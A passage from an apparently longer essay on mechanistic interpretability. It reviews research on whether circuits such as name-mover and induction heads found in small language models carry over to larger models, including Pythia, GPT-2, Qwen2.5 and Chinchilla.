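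XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little data to rule out candidate circuits. Richer tasks allow more varied tests, but larger networks also contain far more candidate circuits. The experiment therefore does not establish how ambiguous circuit explanations are in language models.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Researchers might be able to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm even if they can't be sure which algorithm it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define this kind of equivalence without requiring anyone to state the algorithm first. In their terms, a network is an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

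Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter components of a network that have no causal role in the behaviour, which gives a variant with the same interpretation. They then test whether the original's internal activations are more similar to its variant's or to the second network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. They repeat this many times, with each network taking a turn as the original. The score is 0 if a network's own variant is closer every time, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the comparison is then no better than chance at distinguishing the two networks.

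Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count to detect duplicates. They built a transformer by hand for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

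The intermediate score of 0.43 is useful because it expresses sameness of mechanism as a matter of degree, which seems right given the debate over Clock and Pizza. Sun and Toneva have also applied the method to the pretrained language models GPT-2 and Pythia. The method is still subject to the extrapolator's circle, because it requires access to the internals of both models and enough knowledge of each to say which components don't matter.

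### Backup pathways

Deciding which components matter is difficult even within one model. The backups mentioned earlier were later layers in Chinchilla 7B, a language model that McGrath and colleagues studied in 2023. These layers made up for about 70 per cent of an earlier layer's lost contribution, an effect researchers call self-repair. Self-repair goes further than the spare circles in a Pizza network, because the later layers change what they contribute when an earlier one is missing.

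Suppose that one layer adds 10 points to the score for "Vantongeren" and later layers add 2. If ablating the first layer causes the later ones to add 9 instead, the total falls only from 12 to 9, so the layer looks much less important than it was. The ablation is a proper intervention in Woodward's sense, but it affects the output by two routes, and one largely cancels the other.

A researcher can separate the two by holding the later layers' activations at their original values during the ablation. The score then drops by the full 10 points. This drop measures what the layer contributes directly in normal operation, while the 3-point drop measures how much the model depends on the layer once the later layers have adjusted.

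Self-repair can therefore distort a comparison between a small model and a larger one. If the larger model has more backup components, ablating the same kind of attention head will affect its output less, even if the head does the same work in both models. Someone who looked only at the total effect could conclude that the larger model no longer used the mechanism, when it only had more backups for it.

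## Comparing circuits across models of different size

Researchers can also look for the same circuit in language models of several sizes. They should expect to find it if the universality hypothesis is true. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states this hypothesis as follows: analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature is a property of the input that part of a network responds to, such as a curve in an image.

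In four image classifiers with different architectures, Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two features can be highly correlated and still differ, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies might.

If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up what a new model contains. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". If it were partly true, some findings would carry over and others would need fresh work in each model. Extrapolating to a stronger model would then be difficult, because researchers would have to know in advance which findings will carry over.

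### A circuit for choosing between two names

Many comparisons of language models use a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "After Ilse and Tomas left the library, Tomas handed the book to" and should continue with "Ilse". Repeating a name from the prompt isn't enough, because the prompt contains two names and the wrong one occurs more often.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise its algorithm in three steps: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Tomas" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence)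 use this to steer later heads away from "Tomas". Name-mover heads then attend to "Ilse" and copy it to the output.

This algorithm should fail if the text reads "After Ilse and Tomas left the library, Ilse was tired. Tomas handed the book to", because both names occur twice and neither is left over. But Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still preferred the correct name about 89 per cent of the time on such prompts. The circuit they found behind these answers contained every component of the original circuit and some additional connections. So the original heads were a better guide to the new prompts than the algorithm researchers had attributed to them.

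Circuits do not always carry over well between prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task accounted for the model's behaviour on another version in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Finding "the same circuit" in a larger model is therefore evidence only about the kind of sentence tested.

### One model family at many sizes

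Tigges, Hanna and colleagues made the first broad comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only behaviour in larger models, up to 12 billion. The models had to choose the right name, choose a pronoun of the right gender, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete a range of years with a later year. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

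Models of different sizes learned each task after training on about the same amount of text. Name-mover heads, for instance, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as or just before the models began to predict the right name. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this is because all Pythia models train on the same data and so are exposed to each task equally often. If they are right, the timing could differ in a model trained on other text.

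They tested whether the algorithm stayed the same across sizes on the name task only, and only in models with 160 million parameters or more, because the smallest model never learned the task. For each step, they measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected kind. The share was more than 70 per cent at the last step, where the expected heads were name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a repeated name. It was generally above 50 per cent at the other steps. The algorithm was therefore broadly the same at every size tested, but at some steps nearly half of the effect could come from heads that did something else.

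The details varied more. Duplicate-token heads played a part in the larger models but not in the 160-million-parameter one, and individual heads could swap roles during training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, because more heads took on the same role. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A circuit can still make up a smaller share of a larger network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuits contained 29 to 32 per cent of the connections in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but only 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

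The main weakness of this evidence is that all the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks, which Tigges and colleagues had chosen to be learnable by small models. Their results show that a mechanism can survive an increase in size, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a larger model is also better at the task. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that the pattern would differ on harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions.

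### Using a small model's circuit to correct a larger one

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used the circuit from GPT-2 Small to explain and correct errors in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. They first confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has all the same kinds of head, although one kind behaves differently. In GPT-2 Small, "negative mover" heads attend to all the names and lower their scores. The corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name, which helps the model choose the right name. This head had a larger effect on the choice than any other head.

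They then gave GPT-2 Medium a different task, in which it had to name the colour of one object in a list, such as the pencil in "a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter". The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its circuit for this task shared 25 of 32 heads with its circuit for names. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not steer the model away from the wrong ones.

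Merullo and colleagues used the circuit for names to design a fix. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

The researchers used their knowledge of the right answer to direct the heads, so some improvement was expected. The effect on later heads is better evidence. After the change, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The circuit from GPT-2 Small correctly predicted this response, even though the intervention was on a larger model performing another task.

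In a preliminary test, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for each of the two tasks in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads in both models were still mover heads. A prediction based on GPT-2 Medium that disabling a few particular heads would impair both tasks would probably have been wrong for GPT-2 XL.

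### A skill that the smaller models lack

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. It chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25 and 26 per cent, about what guessing among four options would achieve. The 7-billion-parameter version did slightly better, at 32 per cent, when scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter.

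Existing methods worked on the large model. Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that accounted for 80 per cent of the direct contributions to the correct letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's accuracy. "Content gatherer" heads collect information from the text of the correct answer, and "correct letter" heads use it to find the matching letter and raise its score. The correct letter heads attended to the letters themselves, although Lieberum and colleagues note that one might have expected the model to attend to the answer's text and retrieve the letter from there, much as an induction head would.

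Their explanation of these heads was incomplete. They suspected that the heads track an option's place in the list ("the third item"), whatever its label. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The heads evidently depended partly on the familiar letters.

This study shows that researchers can analyse a circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters, but it does not test extrapolation from a smaller one. The two smaller versions lacked the skill, so they had no circuit for it to extrapolate from. The same will be true of any skill that first appears in a stronger model. Some parts of the new circuit may still resemble parts found in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found heads that collect information about the object in the question, and called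 them content gatherers because their role resembled that of the heads in Chinchilla.

### Five ways in which two circuits can match

Results like these are hard to compare until we specify what is supposed to be the same. Trott distinguishes five "axes of correspondence" between components in different models. The examples below apply them to name-mover heads.

| Axis | Example of a claim about two models |
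|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that copy the correct name to the output. |
| Positional | These heads are about halfway through each model's layers. |
| Developmental | The heads form in both models after about 5 billion tokens of training. |
| Relational | In both models, the heads receive information from S-inhibition heads in earlier layers. |
| Configurational | The heads' parameters lie in the same region of the space of possible values. |

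Tigges and colleagues found evidence for functional, developmental and relational claims within the Pythia family. A forecaster needs to distinguish between kinds of claim, because a larger model can satisfy one and not another. For example, a monitoring tool that reads a particular layer relies on a positional claim, so it could fail on a larger model even if that model uses the same algorithm.

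Trott's own experiment, on the previous-token heads described earlier, supports a developmental claim better than a positional one. For each seed at each model size, Trott tracked the strongest attention to the preceding token during training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The only positional similarity across sizes was a slight tendency for this attention to peak in the middle layers.

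The correlations add little to the finding about timing. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 training steps, when the heads were only starting to form, and any two models whose heads appear at about that point will produce curves that stay flat and then rise.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment also leaves open whether they have the same function. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) distinguishes attention patterns from function and examines the kinds of head found in the name circuit in three models with about a billion active parameters each.

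### A circuit that changes position

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) disabled attention heads and found a large change of position within one model family. The study compared three Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion. Each Pythia head computes its own query, key and value, whereas Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own query but shares keys and values with the other heads in its group. This sharing reduces the computing resources needed to run the model.

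In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the most important head for choosing the right name was in layer 23, the last layer. In both larger models, it was in layer 0, the first. Venkatesh also tested factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital of France is". The most important head for that task was in layer 4 at 0.5 billion parameters and layer 0 at 1.5 billion. In Pythia, by contrast, the most important head for choosing names stayed between half and two-thirds of the way through the layers.

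The families also differed in how many heads each task depended on. In every Qwen2.5 model, disabling one head removed at least 80 per cent of the preference for the correct name, while the same reduction required disabling two to five heads in the Pythia models. For facts that all the models in a family knew, the numbers were one for Qwen2.5 and 50 to 135 for Pythia. (Venkatesh elsewhere gives eight instead of one for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which is still far below 50.) Induction heads showed a similar contrast. Size cannot explain the difference, because Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model needed 50 heads for factual recall and Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter model needed one. Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is.

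The study has a single author, and the two model families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require models that differ only in attention. The comparison still shows that two models of nearly equal size can have very different circuits.

General damage to the model might also explain the move to layer 0. Every later layer builds on layer 0's output, so disabling a head there could impair the model in general. This would explain why two unrelated tasks both seemed to depend on layer 0 in the same two models. Venkatesh found that disabling heads in other layers did no comparable harm, but this doesn't rule out general damage, because the rest of the network depends less on those layers.

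One result does suggest a more specific effect. When Venkatesh disabled the top head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model went from scoring the correct name 1.37 higher to scoring the wrong name 1.03 higher, rather than becoming indifferent between them. But a damaged model might favour the wrong name simply because it occurs twice. Measuring how much the same ablation harms predictions on ordinary text would help decide between these explanations.

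Even if the circuits did move, the larger models could be running the same algorithm in a different place. Disabling heads one at a time shows which heads a task depends on, but not what they compute.

### Resemblance within and between families

Sun and Toneva used their test for shared algorithms to compare GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the name task. The models clustered by family. Scores averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, where 1 means that the test cannot tell two models apart. On average, a model resembled a much larger one from its own family more than it resembled any model from the other.

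This fits a known difference between the circuits. Copy-suppression heads work against the correct answer in the original GPT-2 Small circuit, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia. The families were not completely separate, however, since the 160-million-parameter Pythia model scored unusually high with GPT-2 Medium, and the 410-million-parameter one with GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Medium also has a head that helpfully suppresses the repeated name, which might explain the first exception but does not explain the second. Sun and Toneva are unsure of the cause of either.

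Models in the same family may also score high without sharing an algorithm. The test compares activations, and training on the same data could make these similar even in models that solve the task differently. Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks they built by hand, which could not reveal this problem because those networks were not trained on data.

A more direct test is to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, did this for Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They scored the importance of each attention head and MLP layer in the smaller model, and used five tasks to learn how these scores map onto components of the larger one. They then applied the mapping to a sixth task and measured how much of the larger model's behaviour the predicted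 circuit preserved.

Averaged over six such tests, the predicted circuits scored 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random mapping. Circuits found directly in the larger model scored only 0.38, mainly because the direct method barely beat the random mapping on two arithmetic tasks. On the name task, the prediction scored 0.31, only slightly better than random. Predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen2.5.

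These results give some support to extrapolating circuits from one model to a modestly larger one in the same family. But learning the mapping requires interventions on the larger model, so the method cannot predict the circuits of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

### How far the comparisons reach

The best evidence that a mechanism stays the same across model sizes is that, in one family, the same kinds of attention head carry out roughly the same steps of a simple task in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Comparable evidence is lacking for larger models. Venkatesh's comparison extends to 7 billion parameters but is mainly about where circuits are and how many heads they depend on, rather than what those heads do. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has no smaller counterpart with the same skill to compare it with. Shao and colleagues note that most research on circuits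 uses models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Developers seldom publish the size of leading models, so it is hard to say exactly how far the models in these studies are from the current frontier. But even Chinchilla, from 2022, is 25 times as large as the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits. The difference in training may matter even more, because they did not study post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement.

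Researchers could learn more about stronger models from a task that a small model performs badly and a larger one performs well. The coloured-objects task is a good candidate. Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 Medium often fails at it because the model hasn't yet worked out which object the question concerns when it reaches the inhibition heads. A deeper model might compute this information in earlier layers, or have more inhibition heads in later ones. In either case, the larger model would perform better with the same kind of circuit. Researchers could check this by finding its inhibition heads and testing whether they attend to the wrong colours without intervention.

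## Induction heads, projected from two-layer models to large ones

Induction heads are a good test of projecting a mechanism, because the researchers who described them stated the projection explicitly and others have since checked it. A group at Anthropic first worked out how these heads repeat text by analyzing the parameters of a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then argued that similar heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning means that a model improves at a task or prediction by using material in the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

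Some parts of this projection could be right while others are wrong. For example, large models might contain induction heads that form at a different point in training, copy in a different way or contribute little to in-context learning.

### How two heads repeat a name

Suppose that each word is one token and that a text begins "Ilse Vantongeren arrived late. Ilse". The circuit predicts "Vantongeren" in four steps.

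1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information forward. The vector at "Vantongeren" now also records that the preceding word was "Ilse".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these updated vectors, so the key at "Vantongeren" represents "Ilse". Researchers call this key composition, because the output of one head feeds into the keys of another.
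3. At the second "Ilse", the induction head's query represents the current word. It matches the key at "Vantongeren", so the head attends there.
4. The value at "Vantongeren" represents that word itself. The head adds this information to the vector at the second "Ilse", which raises the score of "Vantongeren" as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this because an attention head compares two positions using only the vectors at those positions, and without an earlier head, the vector at "Vantongeren" contains nothing about the word before it. The circuit doesn't depend on a stored list of which words follow which, so it works for names that never occurred in training and even for random tokens.

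Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to produce the same behaviour, which they call pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds a position code to each token's vector. At the second "Ilse", an earlier head attends to the first "Ilse" and copies its code, which stands for position 1. The induction head shifts this code forward by one in its query, so it attends to position 2, where "Vantongeren" is. Here the earlier head changes the induction head's query instead of its keys.

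So even the best-known circuit in language models is multiply realizable. Some predictions depend on which mechanism a head uses. A head that relies on key composition should stop working if the previous-token heads are disabled, and *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports a case in which removing two previous-token heads lowered an induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. A head that relies on pointer arithmetic should be much less affected. Models that keep position codes out of the tokens' vectors, such as those Olsson and colleagues trained, cannot use pointer arithmetic.

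### Evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the "full-scale" ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The parameters of models with MLP layers were too complicated to analyse directly, so the researchers defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). In the large models, a head that does both therefore counts as an induction head, whatever circuit produces this behaviour.

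They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, so the model's probability for the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position. This happened at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models, and induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

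The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they became much better at predicting repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Two things that appear together during training need not cause each other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In an ordinary transformer, the key at position *j* depends on the vector at that position. In their "smeared key" models, each head used a mixture of that key and the previous one:

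new key at *j* = *w* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *w*) × (key at *j* − 1)

The model learned the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. Because a smeared key already contains information about the preceding token, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys developed strong in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This intervention on the training process supports the view that induction heads are the simplest way for a transformer to gain this ability. A large model has the capacity to gain it in other ways as well, and Olsson and colleagues rated the experiment as only weak evidence about large models.

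Their most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, disabling these heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues had full access to the full-scale models but did not run ablations on them, because extrapolating took less compute. Larger models have more heads and each test takes more compute, so they estimate that the compute needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. At that rate, testing a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute.

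### Argument 6

The last of the six arguments Olsson and colleagues presented is an explicit extrapolation. Small and large models looked alike on every measurement. All models with more than one layer went through the abrupt change and formed induction heads at the same time. The amount of in-context learning was about the same across these models, both before the change and after it. The researchers asked at what size the mechanism would have changed if it were different in large models, and why none of their measurements showed this. They thought the simplest explanation was that the mechanism is the same.

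In Steel's terms, this is closer to simple induction than to comparative process tracing, because it compares outward signs of the mechanism instead of its stages. Different mechanisms can have similar outward signs, as happened during the training of the modular-addition network.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They graded the evidence for each argument, labeling the ablations in small models "strong, causal" and Argument 6 "analogy". They also described the alternative they found most compelling. Larger models have more heads, so they can have other kinds of head that depend on the output of earlier ones. If all such "composition heads", including induction heads, form during the same abrupt change, then above some model size the other kinds could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Because they stated this alternative in advance,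 later experiments could count against the projection.

### Whether large models have the heads

The projection that larger models contain induction heads has held up well. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) applied the same behavioural definition to OPT-66B, a public model with about five times as many parameters as the largest model in the original study. They found a small set of heads, in the upper half of the network, with high scores for both prefix matching and copying. Other researchers have found induction heads in several more model families, including Qwen2.5 and Llama.

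The number of heads involved is much less predictable. Venkatesh tested whether models could predict the second token of a pair when the first reappeared later in a random sequence, and disabled heads until the models had lost 80 per cent of this ability. This took 22 heads in Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model and 28 in its 6.9-billion-parameter model, but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest Pythia model in the comparison, with 160 million parameters, did worse than chance before any heads were disabled, so it had no ability to remove.

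It is also less certain that the heads in large models belong to the circuit found in two-layer models. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, disabled a previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which it should not have been able to do if it worked as in the simple two-layer circuit. But where the current token had several different successors in the text, the induction head almost completely lost its ability to attend to the right one.

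Another previous-token head might have kept the basic matching working, as backup heads do elsewhere, but the previous-token head still did something that it doesn't do in the two-layer circuit. In terms of Trott's five axes, there is good evidence that small and large models match in function, but weaker evidence that the same heads connect in the same way.

### When the heads form

The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens from Olsson and colleagues could be far off for another developer's model, because all the full-scale models they studied trained on the same data in the same order. The timing is approximate even for those models, because the researchers saved snapshots only each time the number of training steps had doubled, with one at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about twice that.

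Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, investigated what determines the timing. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences that the model processes before each change to its parameters) and different context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also included public Pythia models, so that the whole set ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With *B* for batch size and *C* for context size, induction heads begin to form after about this many tokens:

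*N* = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

The formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and about 410 million for batches of 512 sequences of that length. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. The number of parameters made no significant difference, so Aoyama and colleagues left it out of the formula.

This partly vindicates the original projection. The timing carries over from small models to large ones if developers train them in the same way, but the number of tokens before induction heads form depends on the training recipe. The causal argument for projection needs evidence from experiments like these, which vary the recipe.

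The formula does not closely match the results from the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which processed about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192 tokens. For these values it gives about 0.4 billion tokens, but the abrupt change came at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the heads start to form. They also tested sequences of only up to 2,048 tokens, and in the study by Olsson and colleagues the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

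An induction circuit that forms early mainly affects the early part of training. *What Survives the Reset* studies models given a preliminary round of training on natural language. After 10 million words of the main training, their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 45 per cent lower than that of models without this preparation. Transplanting only the induction circuit into an untrained model provided about 80 per cent of the benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words the prepared models were just 1 per cent better, but the circuit could still have been useful, since the other models had had time to learn their own.

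### What the heads copy

The two-layer circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the test for induction heads on random tokens but also make looser matches. When a text repeats the same content in English, French and German, one head attends to the corresponding next word in another language. Another matches phrases of the same type. The researchers gave the model lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each followed by a number that stood for its type. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to the number after "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, even though "grey bird" shares a word with the new line. Across similar problems, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on correct positions.

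These are a few examples that the researchers selected, so they show what such heads can do but not how common the heads are. Saanum and colleagues tested a related ability systematically in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They arranged a small set of random tokens in several orders and repeated these arrangements in a random sequence. The token *c*, for example, might come before *a* in one arrangement and before *b* in another. Copying whatever followed *c* last time would often be wrong, so the model had to work out which arrangement it was in.

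All three models learned to predict these sequences. When the researchers disabled every induction head, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had another way to make part of the predictions. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

Some induction heads in earlier layers attended to all previous successors of a token, much as the two-layer circuit would. Others, in later layers, learned during the sequence to attend to the correct successor. Saanum and colleagues traced this ability to heads that carry forward information about the preceding context. The same difference appeared in ordinary text. In one passage about San Antonio and San Francisco, the narrator enjoys the Alamo. When the word "San" came up again, an earlier head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while a later head attended more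 to "Antonio".

Copying therefore carries over to larger models, but their induction heads can do more than those in the two-layer circuit. A forecaster who knew only that circuit would correctly predict that a larger model repeats "Vantongeren" after a single woman called Ilse, but would wrongly expect confusion when a story has two women of that name and the context makes clear which one is meant. The prediction that a misspelt first name disrupts the copying is also less certain, because a head that matches similar words across languages might match similar spellings too.

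### How much in-context learning they explain

Argument 6 mainly concerned how much in-context learning induction heads account for, and this part of the projection has fared worst. The first test on a larger model seemed to support it. Bansal and colleagues ranked the 4,608 attention heads of OPT-66B by their importance for 14 tasks, most of them tests of reading, reasoning or common sense. Removing the least important 70 per cent barely changed average accuracy. The important heads overlapped with the induction heads, particularly when the prompt included solved examples. But the overlap does not show whether those heads are important because they perform induction or because they also do something else.

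*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) separated these possibilities by comparing induction heads with function vector heads, which Todd and colleagues identified in 2024. The output of a function vector head encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", the task is to give the opposite, so the answer is "slow".

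To find these heads, researchers record each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. They shuffle the answers so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task ("hot: short, tall: cold, fast:"), run the model on it, and overwrite one head's output with the recorded average. The more this raises the model's score for the correct answer, "slow", the higher the head's function vector score.

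Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They gave each attention head an induction score and a function vector score, and called the top 2 per cent on each score induction heads and function vector heads. In seven models no head belonged to both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated. Function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

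They then disabled heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, each with ten solved examples in the prompt. In the first experiment, which ignored the overlap between the two sets of heads, disabling the top induction heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads, consistent with earlier studies, but less than disabling function vector heads. In the second, they disabled induction heads but spared any that were also among the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

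In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally, but in larger models function vector heads mattered more, and the gap widened with size. A researcher who studied only the smallest model would have overestimated the role of induction heads in all the larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt regard this change as evidence against strong versions of the universality hypothesis. Measuring how strongly each head performs its characteristic operation would not have revealed the change, because induction scores were similar across sizes and function vector scores had no clear relation to size.

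The second experiment may miss some of induction's contribution, because it spares heads that rank high on both scores, and those heads might help with a task partly through induction. But this omission cannot explain why function vector heads with lower induction scores matter so much.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt mainly used a different measure from Olsson and colleagues, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few examples. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. When Yin and Steinhardt also used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

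Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, so copying what followed last time improves predictions more as the text goes on. In the few-shot tests, the correct answer, such as "slow", did not appear in the prompt, so an induction head could not copy it.

A later study by Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, suggests another reason. They disabled 9 per cent of the heads in models with about 3 billion parameters and measured the damage at each position in a text. Disabling function vector heads hurt predictions early in the text and the damage then stayed roughly constant, whereas the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing at later positions.

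Suppose that a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a token-loss difference of 0.4. If disabling the function vector heads adds 0.3 to both losses, the model is worse but the difference is still 0.4. If disabling the induction heads adds 0.1 to the first loss and 0.3 to the second, the difference falls to 0.2. The difference falls only when disabling heads raises the loss more at the 500th token than at the 50th.

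This also weakens Argument 6, which relied on the difference being about 0.4 nats in models of every size. Olsson and colleagues found that large models predict better than small ones at every position, and that most of this advantage arises within the first ten tokens. A measure that starts at the 50th token leaves out most of that advantage, so it could easily stay constant while the larger models' mechanisms changed.

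The projection may still be right on its original measure, the token-loss difference, because nobody has shown that induction heads contribute less than half of that difference in large models. For few-shot learning, which is closer to what most people mean by in-context learning, the evidence is against the projection in the models above a billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

### From induction head to function vector head

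Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000, or about 32 billion tokens. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these fell as their function vector scores rose. The heads that ended up as induction heads never had high function vector scores.

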